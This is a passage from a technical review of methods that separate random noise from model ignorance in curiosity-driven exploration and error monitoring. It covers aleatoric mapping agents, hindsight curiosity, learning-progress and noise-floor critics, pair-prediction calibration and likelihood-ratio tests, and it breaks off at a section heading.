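The aleatoric mapping agents in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* use a neural network with two outputs, one for the average next observation and one for its variance. The reward is

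r = e² − ηv

where e² is the squared error, v the predicted variance (both summed over the parts of the observation) and η a weight, usually 1 or 2. For each part of the observation, training minimises

e²/v + λ ln v

where λ controls how readily the network predicts noise. This loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ and η both at 1, the reward therefore averages zero wherever the model has stopped improving, whatever the reason.

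The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was followed by the same image again, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. For a network trained on squared error alone, the reward stayed much larger on the random pairs. The two-output network learned to predict a high variance for the random pairs, which made the rewards for the two kinds of pair equal.

In the grid of rooms where one action triggers noise, the agents explored almost as well with the noise as without it, but only when λ was set well. With λ = 0.1, an agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. In theory 1 is the correct value, and 0.1 makes the fitted variance ten times too large. The paper attributes the better result with 0.1 to the very sparse observations in this environment, which made the network less likely to predict uncertainty.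 The designers also cut off negative rewards to compensate for overestimates. The successful agent therefore had a well-tuned penalty for noise, but not necessarily an accurate estimate of it.

The method also handled noise that was already part of a game. In the Atari game Bank Heist, banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. An ordinary curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, which explodes at unpredictable times. The same agent did not get stuck doing this when a predicted variance was subtracted from its reward.

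Hou and colleagues got less favourable results with aleatoric mapping agents. In the simulated car task, the agents covered only 33% of the possible positions and speeds without noise and 13% with it. On the digit pairs, the rewards differed between the random and predictable pairs until they reached zero after about 400 steps.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, ask whether an outcome makes sense in retrospect, which avoids having to estimate the size of the noise. For example, a gambler who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can now infer that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that, the loss follows from the rules. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't make this inference and would still have something to learn.

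Three neural networks turn this idea into a reward. A generator looks at the situation x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a "hindsight vector" z, a list of 256 numbers. A reconstructor f then tries to rebuild the outcome from x, a and z. A critic estimates how much x and a reveal about z, by learning to tell the z that belongs to a transition from those that belong to others. The reward is the average of

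‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖²/λ + ln [p(z | x, a)/p(z)]

over the possible outcomes, where λ is a weight. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second averages zero if z is independent of the situation and the action, and is positive otherwise. Without it, z could simply copy the outcome, and the reward would vanish before the agent had learned anything.

If a television shows one of eight channels at random, z can be the channel number. The reconstructor can rebuild the picture from z, and nothing in the situation helps predict z, so both terms fall to zero. In a new corridor, z should not contain the view around the corner, because that view depends on where the agent is. The reconstruction error therefore stays high until the reconstructor has learned the corridor.

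Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the environment and the learned model, and that the reward can fall to zero if the networks can represent the environment. This is attractive because the KL divergence is the part of average surprise caused by a wrong model, and the method never has to estimate the entropy. But the divergence depends on x, the agent's description of the situation. If x leaves out the hidden switch and the last drift, left and right are equally likely given x, so a model that predicts an even chance has a KL divergence of zero.

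Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to an existing agent rewarded for prediction error. The agents had to get past four blocks in a maze while seeing only a small area around them. When the blocks moved at random, the original agent rarely got past the first two, while the hindsight agent explored the whole maze. In another test, an agent's view filled with random pixels whenever it chose to do nothing. The original agent kept choosing to do nothing, while the hindsight agent did as well as it had without noise.

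The difference was also large in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The researchers used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. With only curiosity as a reward, the original agent made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two performed about equally well.

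### Comparing the error with its recent level

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, uses a second network to forecast the first network's error. The first network predicts the next observation. The second learns from a queue of recent errors, 100 or 128 of them in most experiments, which the first network made before its latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − ln(MSE)

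where MSE is the current mean squared error and g(o, a) is the forecast of its logarithm. If an update cuts the error by 10%, the reward is about 0.105, whether the error was 9 or 900 before. In front of static, the update doesn't reduce the error, so the reward averages zero, although it still fluctuates from step to step.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, so it is zero only when the information gain is zero. Information gain here is Bayesian surprise in the form that Itti and Baldi use. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is hard to extend beyond that. The result is as much a reason for caution as a reason to use the reward in a monitor, because Bayesian surprise also vanishes when an agent becomes certain of a wrong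 model.

The method guided exploration well. On the digit pairs, the rewards reached zero after about 150 steps. In the three-room maze, the agent visited 1,348 of 2,176 places on average across the versions with and without noise, 7.6% more than with the next best method. In Space Invaders, adding actions that produced random photographs reduced the method's score by only 3.9%, whereas the method that scored highest without noise scored zero once those actions were available.

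### Learning the noise floor

The noise floor is the prediction error that further learning cannot remove. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a separate network, the critic, to estimate this floor for each situation.

One method starts from an ideal reward that would take a lot of computation. After every update, the agent would recalculate its errors on everything it had seen and receive the total improvement as its reward. Over a whole training run, most of these terms cancel. If the error on one observation goes from 5 to 4 to 3 to 2, the improvements add up to 3, which is the first error minus the last. So if later rewards are not discounted, the agent can earn the same total by receiving each observation's first error minus its error at the end of training.

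The agent doesn't know that final error in advance, so the critic estimates it. The reward is

r = e − φ(s, a)

where e is the world model's error before it learns from the observation, and φ(s, a) is the critic's estimate for that state and action. After each update, the critic learns from the error that the world model still makes on the same observation. Bhaskara and Wang expected the critic to learn faster than the world model, because it only has to predict how large the error will be, not what comes next.

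Their formula includes two older rewards as special cases. If the floor is zero everywhere, the reward is the raw prediction error. If the floor is the error immediately after the update, the reward is the improvement from a single update, which is a simple version of Schmidhuber's proposal.

The test environment was a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the right half, every visit produced a new random pattern. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the noise floor there is

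√(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07

The agent started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the averages of five runs.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable cells | Share of late training spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the observations | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Improvement from one update | 2.94 | 32% |
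| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation, given the positions | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |

These errors cover only the 450 cells with fixed patterns, where a perfect model would score zero. They measure how much each agent learned about the predictable half, not how accurately it estimated the noise. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07 in this half too, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing useful about the fixed patterns.

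The world model learned clearly faster with the neural critic than with the lookup table, and its error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps instead of 25,300. The final errors are too close to rank with confidence, since the lookup table did better in two of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for visit counts to time wasted on random cells, but the visit-count agent spent more of its late training on learnable cells than the random walker did. The order of the visits, or interference between successive updates, presumably matters too.

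The critic's own estimates came within 5% of the true floor on the random cells after only 400 steps. However, this kind of noise is unusually easy to learn. Once the model predicts about 0.5 for every pixel, its error is close to 7.07 whatever the pattern, so the critic only has to learn a nearly constant number. On gravel, the robot's error changes from one step to the next, so the critic would have to average over many steps.

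### What the scores would do as alarms

None of these researchers tested their score as an alarm. The hidden switch shows what would happen if the world model and the noise estimate had both finished learning. The table assumes that neither has access to the previous drift.

| Method | Error at each step | Estimated noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 9 (squared) | 9 | 0 |
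| Curiosity in Hindsight | 3 cm left or right | Direction of the push, stored in z | 0 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | ln 9 = 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 3 cm | 3 cm | 0 |

The scores would be the same if a coin toss decided the direction of every push. Raising no alarm would then be correct, because nothing could predict the drift, but with the switch it is a missed detection.

Bhaskara and Wang describe this effect themselves, writing that with a limited model, the baseline "also absorbs the epistemic error this model cannot reduce". They consider this an efficient use of the model's capacity. For exploration they are right, because more readings from beside the fan would never improve the model.

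For a monitor, the same subtraction removes the evidence of misspecification, which matters because the robot may have to pass the fan whether or not it can learn anything there. The less a model can learn, the higher its noise floor, and the more of its error the monitor treats as noise. A model that could learn nothing would have no excess error, however wrong its predictions were.

Jarrett and colleagues likewise point out that the world looks random to an agent whose world model has too little capacity. They expect the hindsight vector to capture some of this apparent randomness, and they count this as an advantage because it removes another trap for curious agents.

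But their second term could reveal some of these errors. Suppose the critic received the previous drift as input but the reconstructor were too simple to use it. The critic could learn that z alternates between left and right. Given the previous drift, the probability of the correct z is 1 instead of 1/2, so the second term would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step. A designer could set an alarm on this term. But the critic only estimates a lower bound, so a low value might mean the critic was too weak to find the pattern.

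Noise causes a different problem for two of the scores. The reward of an aleatoric mapping agent with η = 1 is closely related to entropy-centred surprise. For a single Gaussian reading,

e² − v = 2v × (z² − 1)/2

where z is now the error measured in predicted spreads. The reward is entropy-centred surprise multiplied by twice the predicted variance. Its average is zero when the model is right, which is enough for exploration, but its fluctuations are a hundred times larger on gravel, where the spread is 10 centimetres instead of 1. If the designer sets a threshold that gives false alarms on 2.3% of steps on the quiet floor, the same threshold gives them on 31% of steps on gravel. For Curiosity-Critic with an accurate noise floor, the figure is 34%.

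Dividing by the predicted spread solves this. The logarithm in Learning Progress Monitoring has the same effect, because it compares errors by their ratio. Its reward is negative when the error is larger than the forecast, so a monitor would have to reverse the sign.

### Noise floors that stop learning and noise floors that continue

A noise floor learned before deployment can still reveal errors that appear later, provided the critic stops updating it. Suppose the robot's drift on the quiet floor has a spread of 1 centimetre, and its world model correctly predicts an average drift of zero. The critic then learns an average error size of 0.80 centimetres. The designer fixes the world model so that it can't adapt after deployment. If a worn wheel then starts to pull the robot 2 centimetres to the right at every step, the average error size rises to 2.02 centimetres, 1.22 above the learned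 value.

The lookup table in Bhaskara and Wang's experiment stores a running average of the errors in each cell, with a 10% weight on the newest error. If the robot's critic kept learning this way, the effect of the worn wheel would become part of its expected error within a few seconds.

| Readings since the wheel failed | Average excess, frozen floor | Average excess, floor that keeps learning |
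|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 cm | 1.10 cm |
| 10 | 1.22 cm | 0.43 cm |
| 22 | 1.22 cm | 0.12 cm |
| 44 | 1.22 cm | 0.01 cm |

A monitor with the learning floor has a short time to detect a sudden change and may never detect a gradual one. If the average error grows by 0.001 centimetres with each reading, the running average follows so closely that the excess stays at about 0.009 centimetres. After 10,000 readings, or about 17 minutes at ten readings a second, the average error has grown by 10 centimetres, all of which would appear as excess if the floor were frozen.

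Learning Progress Monitoring also adapts to changes quickly, because its second network learns to predict the error from a short queue of recent errors. Once errors from after the change have filled the queue and the network has learned from them, it predicts the larger error. An aleatoric mapping agent does the same if it keeps training its variance output.

The robot's response to an alarm can speed this up. In Curiosity-Critic, if the critic underestimates the noise in some place, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collecting data until the estimate is right. Bhaskara and Wang rightly describe this as a self-correcting loop. But if a robot stopped to collect readings whenever its alarm went off, the floor would rise to include the error, and the alarm would stop while the wheel was still faulty. A neural critic could also raise the floor in places the robot hasn't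 revisited, because it generalises between similar situations.

A frozen floor includes any error already present when the critic learned it, so it would not reveal the hidden switch. If the designer freezes it too early, it can also include error that more training would remove. In the grid experiment, the critic's estimate for the learnable cells rose during the first 500 steps, following the errors of the untrained world model, and fell only as the world model improved. In places the robot has never visited, the floor is a guess. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* similarly warns that variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

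A frozen noise floor can also keep raising alarms indefinitely after a harmless change. If someone lays a rougher carpet and the spread increases from 1 centimetre to 2.53, the average error rises to 2.02 centimetres, as it did with the worn wheel. The model still predicts the average drift correctly, and the robot may only need to leave wider margins. The excess error is the same size in both cases, but the signs of the errors would distinguish them, because the worn wheel pushes nearly all of the errors to the right.

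It therefore seems best to keep both floors. The learning floor can adapt to the carpet, while the frozen copy records how large the errors used to be. The designer can set an alarm on the difference between the two. That difference would rise to 1.22 centimetres after either change and stay there until someone found the cause and approved a new reference floor.

### Disagreement among several models

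Instead of estimating the noise, one can train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. With enough data, they should all learn the same average for a random outcome, so their disagreement disappears even though each still makes errors. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the prediction error by the disagreement, so the reward vanishes once the models agree. In practice, very varied noise can keep models disagreeing for a long time. In the simulated car task of Hou and colleagues, an agent rewarded for disagreement covered 91% of the bins without noise but 61% with it. An alarm based on disagreement would also miss any error that all the models share, such as the zero drift that every memoryless model predicts beside the fan.

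## Can observations alone separate randomness from ignorance?

Observations can separate noise from ignorance if the agent sees at least two outcomes of the same situation. If it sees each situation only once, it has to assume that certain situations are alike, and its answer can be wrong if they aren't.

### Two bags of coins

Suppose an agent draws coins from one of two very large bags. The fair bag contains only fair coins. In the trick bag, half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails, but all the coins look the same. If the agent tosses each coin once and throws it away, the best prediction for each toss is a 50% chance of heads, whichever bag it has. Every sequence of tosses is as likely with one bag as with the other, so even a million tosses give no evidence about which bag the agent has.

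Tossing each coin twice quickly distinguishes the two bags. Two tosses of the same coin agree half the time if it comes from the fair bag, and always if it comes from the trick bag. With fair coins, the probability of ten agreeing pairs in a row is only 1 in 1,024.

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a toss has a variance of 0.25 with either bag. Part of this is noise, the average variance of a single coin's tosses. The rest is ignorance about which coin the agent is holding, measured by the variance in the chance of heads between coins. The table adds a mixed bag, in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%.

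| Bag | Heads on a single toss | Two tosses agree | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mixed | 50% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trick | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

In all three bags, the share of agreeing pairs is one half plus twice the ignorance, so the agent can calculate the ignorance by counting pairs. Single tosses reveal only the total of 0.25.

Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove that if a designer has one outcome per situation and uses a copy of it as the second, the model's estimate of its ignorance is actually the total uncertainty. The copies always agree, so the model learns to treat every coin as if it always lands on the same side. Its estimate of ignorance is therefore 0.25 for both bags.

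An assumption can replace the second toss. If the always-heads coins were darker than the others, and the agent assumed that coins of the same shade behave alike, one toss of each coin would be enough. But false assumptions can make an agent confident and wrong. Johnson and colleagues gave an ensemble of neural networks and a standard curve-fitting method a large amount of data that didn't match the methods' assumptions. Both reported low uncertainty in a region where their predictions were wrong.

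### Predicting pairs

Johnson and colleagues turned the second toss into a training method that also works for images and sentences.

1. The designer collects two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, for each situation x.
2. A model learns to predict y₁ from x, and then y₂ from x and y₁ together. Training minimises the total Shannon surprise of the pair.
3. For a new situation, the designer reads off the probability p(y | x) that the model gives to some outcome y.
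4. The designer then feeds y back in as though it were a real first outcome, and reads off the probability p(y | y, x) of getting y again.

The researchers call the use of the extra outcome "cheating", because it resembles a student copying a neighbour's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by copying. The estimate of ignorance is

V = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

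For a coin from the fair bag, a first head doesn't change the prediction, so V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For a coin from the trick bag, a first head makes a second one certain, so V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A model that always predicts 50% is therefore calibrated on either bag. Second-order calibration also requires the model to correctly estimate the variance of the true probabilities among situations it can't tell apart, which is 0 for the fair bag and 0.25 for the trick bag. Johnson and colleagues' main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Such a model may be unable to tell many situations apart, as long as its variance estimates are correct.

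If the pair model is calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. This limits how often the gap can be large. For example, if the model gives each coin in a group a 50% chance of heads and V is 0.0005 for the group, at least 95% of the coins have a true chance between 40% and 60%. Any particular coin may still fall outside that range.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues also provide a check that works when the model is badly calibrated. It uses a separate set of pairs and multiplies the two prediction errors in each:

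(y₁ − p) × (y₂ − p)

Because the two outcomes are independent, their random parts cancel on average when the model's errors on them are multiplied together. This leaves only the squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. If a model gives heads 80% when the true chance is 60%, the product averages 0.04, or 0.2 squared. The ordinary squared error on single tosses averages 0.28, of which 0.24 is noise. With pairs, the designer doesn't have to estimate a noise floor from the model's errors.

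Small errors are still hard to detect. Suppose a robot's model of its sideways drift on gravel is off by 1 centimetre, to the right in some places and to the left in others. If the random drift has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the product of two prediction errors at the same place averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 100. The robot would need around 40,000 pairs to put the average two standard errors above zero.

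### Ambiguous photographs and digits of pi

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. Its prediction might be uncertain because people disagree about a blurry photograph or because the model hasn't learned to recognise the object. They made a harder version by adding more classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual value.

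| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder images, although their actual error nearly tripled. Pair prediction tracked the change closely.

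In another test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as whether a digit is even or how to spell it. For digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, one of its answers was that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N. This answer had a Shannon surprise of 6.1 nats, which could have meant either that the model hadn't learned the digit or that there are many ways to describe it. When the researchers fed the answer back in, its surprise fell to 3.7 nats. The remaining 3.7 nats mostly reflect the variety of possible statements, and the 2.4-nat drop shows that the model was guessing.

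The ratio p(y | x)/p(y | y, x) gives a confidence score, which was 0.09 for that answer. In theory, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the share of false statements is at most one minus the average confidence. The results mostly stayed within this limit. But the model was imperfectly calibrated, and malformed sentences occasionally scored 10,000 or more. The researchers therefore suggest rejecting answers whose score is far from 1 in either direction.

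### Measurements instead of categories

Foglia and colleagues extend the method to continuous quantities such as forces and distances. They prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, the covariance between its two predicted outcomes equals the variance of the true averages among situations the model can't distinguish. Real outcomes of the same situation are independent, so any correlation the model predicts between them comes from its ignorance.

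In a simulated example, tripling the noise hardly changed the estimate of ignorance. The researchers then measured the forces on a wing in a wind tunnel. From each ten-second recording, they took 250 readings at random as first outcomes and another 250 as second outcomes. The model learned from wind speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second. At 4.7 metres per second, outside that range, its estimated ignorance was about 13 times as high on average, although this varied a lot between runs.

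In a test on drone noise, the researchers left out all recordings of one type of propeller. Estimated ignorance rose by 49% for three-bladed propellers, which lie between other types in the data, and by 139% for two-bladed ones, which lie at the edge. Accuracy also fell more for the two-bladed propellers. The results are encouraging, but the theorems assume calibration, which nobody can guarantee under conditions the training data don't cover.

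The covariance also reveals only errors in the predicted average. Suppose a robot can't tell the quiet floor from the gravel. Its average drift is zero on both, so the covariance is zero, even though the robot's predicted spread is wrong everywhere. The designer could detect this by having the robot predict pairs of squared drifts, because the two values in a pair are both small on the quiet floor and usually both large on gravel.

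Observing more than two outcomes per situation reveals more about the situations the model can't tell apart. Suppose 64% of the coins in a bag always land the same way, half of them on heads and half on tails, and the rest are fair. Two tosses of a coin from this bag agree 82% of the time, as with the mixed bag, but four tosses all agree 68.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the mixed bag. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalises second-order calibration to any number of outcomes per situation. It also describes a way to correct an existing model that needs repeated outcomes only for a calibration set, not the whole training set.

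### Testing an estimate of ignorance

A designer may already have a model that reports its ignorance, for example through disagreement in an ensemble, and want to check whether those reports are accurate. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues study how many pairs this check needs for yes-or-no outcomes in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026). Without further restrictions, the error of the check may never shrink, however many pairs the designer collects. They solve this by adding a small random amount to the model's reported probability and variance before anyone uses them.

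They prove that, when the size of this perturbation is fixed, the average error of their check falls at least as fast as (ln n)^1.5/√n, where n is the number of pairs, and that no method's error can fall faster than 1/√n in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as many pairs. The guarantee covers the perturbed model, so the designer has to deploy that version.

The same calculation can correct the model. Ciosek and colleagues deliberately undertrained an ensemble of 20 networks, so that its estimates of its own ignorance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true values. A correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74. They also used votes on the sentiment of weather messages to find messages on which two new voters would disagree. The 5% that the corrected model ranked highest had 46.4 disagreements per 100, close to the best possible 49.8,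 compared with 30.9 for the best method that corrected only the probability. However, they had constructed the scores so that neither the probability nor the variance was informative alone, which favoured their method.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for models that output a spread of probabilities, such as ensembles. The test needs only one outcome per situation. A model is "epistemically calibrated" if, across all situations where it outputs the same spread, the event's frequency equals the average of that spread. Equivalently, the variance of the ensemble members' predictions equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency. Hoarau's estimator groups situations with similar predictions and compares these two quantities in each group. He proves that it converges to the true error as the numbers of observations, members and groups grow.

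Hoarau also proves what he calls an impossibility theorem, which states that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the average gives. The spread therefore can't reveal a bias in the predictions.

This test can't distinguish the two bags. An ensemble whose members all say 50% passes it on both. So does an ensemble in which half the members are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, because its average prediction is also 50%, which matches the frequency of heads. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the reported ignorance is correct, although failing it does show that something is wrong with the model.

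### Do standard estimates separate the two?

Designers of most practical systems have no repeated outcomes, so they use the entropy formula, which counts disagreement among the candidate models as ignorance and the rest as noise. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether the estimates of ignorance and noise measure different things. It compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using two large collections of photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions that the formula can split. These include ensembles, Bayesian approximations and networks that predict their own uncertainty directly.

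On ImageNet, the larger collection, the rank correlation between estimated noise and estimated ignorance was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Images that scored high on one estimate nearly always scored high on the other, so the second estimate added little information.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate estimators, the ordinary entropy of the prediction and the distance of an image's internal representation from those of the training images. But they had tuned the distance measure on the same kind of damaged images they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared when the damage was slightly worse.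 It also measures unfamiliarity, so it can miss a model's errors about familiar things.

Later work mostly supports the finding. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) estimated noise and ignorance with distinct methods and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates for one model. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman) tested eight methods on artificial data with a known truth. The models' systematic bias was often larger than their estimated ignorance and had little relation to it. By contrast, *HybridFlow* (2025) reports some of the lowest correlations among the methods it compared on three sets of measurements. The other *Position* paper, on language-model agents, also concludes that the estimates often can't be separated. It relies on the 2024 benchmark, so it isn't an independent replication.

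A high correlation between the estimates of noise and ignorance doesn't prove that they are wrong, since real noise and real ignorance may occur in the same places. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which each estimate must follow its own true quantity and not respond to changes in the other. One pretrained model failed badly, because its estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.985 with the true noise, compared with 0.312 for a model trained from scratch. Such tests require data with known answers. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets for this purpose.

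### Agents that rarely see the same situation twice

A moving agent usually can't observe exactly the same situation twice. By the time a robot returns to a doorway, the light, the people and its own battery level have changed. Johnson and colleagues got around this problem in a simulation where experts take shortcuts across a frozen lake, avoiding one unsafe patch. The model learned to imitate them but could see the patch only half the time. An ordinary imitator would cross at random when the patch was hidden.

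The researchers trained the model on pairs of expert routes with the patch in the same place. One expert's route across the lake is evidence that the ice along it is safe. So when the patch was hidden, feeding a route across the lake back into the model made that route more probable and lowered the route's confidence score. The model rejected these routes and went around the lake. When it could see the patch, it crossed the lake as the experts did.

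The method worked because the simulation kept the patch in place while each expert chose a route independently. In general, a useful repeat keeps fixed everything that a better model could have predicted and resamples the rest. If something that should stay fixed changes between the two outcomes, ignorance looks like noise and the monitor may miss an error. The monitor may also raise a false alarm if the outcomes share something that should be random, because the shared noise then looks like ignorance.

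| Substitute for a repeat | Assumption | Result if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a simulator | The simulator contains the real hidden causes, and the reset restores them | Ignorance looks like noise |
| Adding a second sensor | The sensors' errors are independent, and the world itself adds no noise | Noise looks like ignorance |
| Splitting one recording in two | The halves are independent samples of the same conditions | Either mistake is possible |
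| Pooling similar states | States that look alike have the same outcome probabilities | Ignorance looks like noise |

Resetting the simulator can reveal the hidden switch beside the fan, because the robot always drifts the same way in both runs if the switch starts in the same position. But a designer who didn't know about the switch would probably have simulated the drift as a random push. The two runs would then agree only half the time, like two tosses of a fair coin.

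A second sensor is easier to add to a real robot, but it repeats only the measurement. Suppose two sensors measure the same drift on gravel, each with an independent error of 1 centimetre. The drift has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and both sensors record it, so the covariance between their readings is 100 square centimetres even if the robot's model is perfect. Comparing the readings shows how much of the variation comes from the sensors, but not whether the robot could have predicted the drift.

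Foglia and colleagues split each drone recording in two, which assumes that one long recording is as good as several separate runs. If the microphone had a fixed error during a recording, both halves would share it and the model would classify it as ignorance. If the wind changed halfway through, the halves would differ and the model would classify the difference as randomness.

Pooling is often the only option for a robot already in operation. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a method that finds the most similar past cases. It classifies uncertainty as noise when their outcomes disagree and as ignorance when they are all far from the present case. Every coin in the trick bag looks the same, so the distance is zero and the outcomes disagree. The method would classify the uncertainty as pure noise, although all of it is ignorance.

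A robot can also create near-repeats on purpose by backing up and driving over the same spot again. This does little harm when the outcome is a small drift, but a robot shouldn't risk a second fall off a ramp to learn whether the first was due to chance.

### Disagreement about the distinction

The boundary between noise and ignorance also depends on the agent. Suppose each coin in the trick bag has a tiny mark that shows which way it will land. An agent with a good camera can learn to read the marks and predict the tosses. If its camera is too blurry, or its model has no variable for the marks, the same tosses stay unpredictable to it however many coins it sees. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* therefore treats the boundary as a choice about where to stop refining a model, not as a property of the world.

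Some researchers think the two categories do more harm than good. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they mix up several ideas, including the spread of the data, the information the model has and its accuracy. It proposes defining uncertainty through the decisions an agent faces. The bags show the appeal of this, because the distinction between them matters only to an agent that can get extra information. A ticket that pays 1 dollar for guessing the next toss correctly is worth 50 cents with either bag. If the agent may toss the coin once before guessing, the ticket is worth 1 dollar with the trick bag and still 50 cents with the fair one.

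*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) objects to calling a term "epistemic" merely because of its place in a formula. It adds a third term, "grounding", which measures the distance between the models' average prediction and the truth. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives each coin in the mixed bag a 50% chance of heads. Their disagreement is zero and their entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for fair coins. Only the grounding term differs, at 0.51 nats instead of zero. Calculating it requires the true probabilities.

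Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young proves that this definition contradicts the usual way of measuring it. To resolve this, he splits ignorance into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Learning is slow if only one observation in 1,000 comes from elsewhere. In Young's example, where outcomes are 90% predictable once the agent knows the cause, at least a quarter of the original ignorance remains after 780 observations.

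The critics are right that no formula can identify ignorance from a model's predictions alone. But tossing the same coin twice can show the difference between the fair and trick bags, so the distinction between randomness and ignorance is sound once the designer has defined what counts as the same situation. For a monitor, that definition should include any hidden cause that the robot could learn about and that would change its plan.

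## Does comparing the model with an alternative work better than measuring surprise?

Comparing the model with an alternative works much better than measuring surprise, provided the alternative resembles the actual failure. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under the alternative divided by their probability under the agent's model. Random noise is improbable under both, so its effect largely cancels. If the model has a systematic error, the ratio rises because the observations are more probable under an alternative that describes the error. The ratio won't reveal an error that none of the available alternatives describe.

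### Why noise cancels

The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between two Shannon surprises:

ln [r(o)/q(o)] = −ln q(o) − [−ln r(o)]

where q is the model and r the rival. If p is the true distribution, the average surprise is H(p) + KL(p‖q) under the model and H(p) + KL(p‖r) under the rival. The entropy drops out, so the average log ratio is

KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r)

The expected log-likelihood ratio of the rival to the model is positive whenever the rival is closer to the truth. Entropy-centred surprise subtracts the model's own estimate of the noise, which may be wrong. In the ratio, the real entropy of the world cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. A change of units also cancels, because it adds the same amount to both surprises.

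A ratio can therefore expose the hidden switch, which kept entropy-centred surprise at zero while the robot drifted 3 centimetres right and left in turn. Suppose the rival predicts that each drift will reverse the previous one, give or take 1 centimetre. Its surprise is 0.92 nats per step, compared with 2.52 for the model, so the odds in its favour grow about fivefold at every step. After ten steps they are nearly 9 million to 1, even though the rival is crude and its predicted spread is far too wide. If a coin toss decided each push instead, the ratio would rightly favour the model, because the rival would be off by 6 centimetres half the time and its surprise would exceed the model's by 16 nats each time.

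### A fair coin against every other coin

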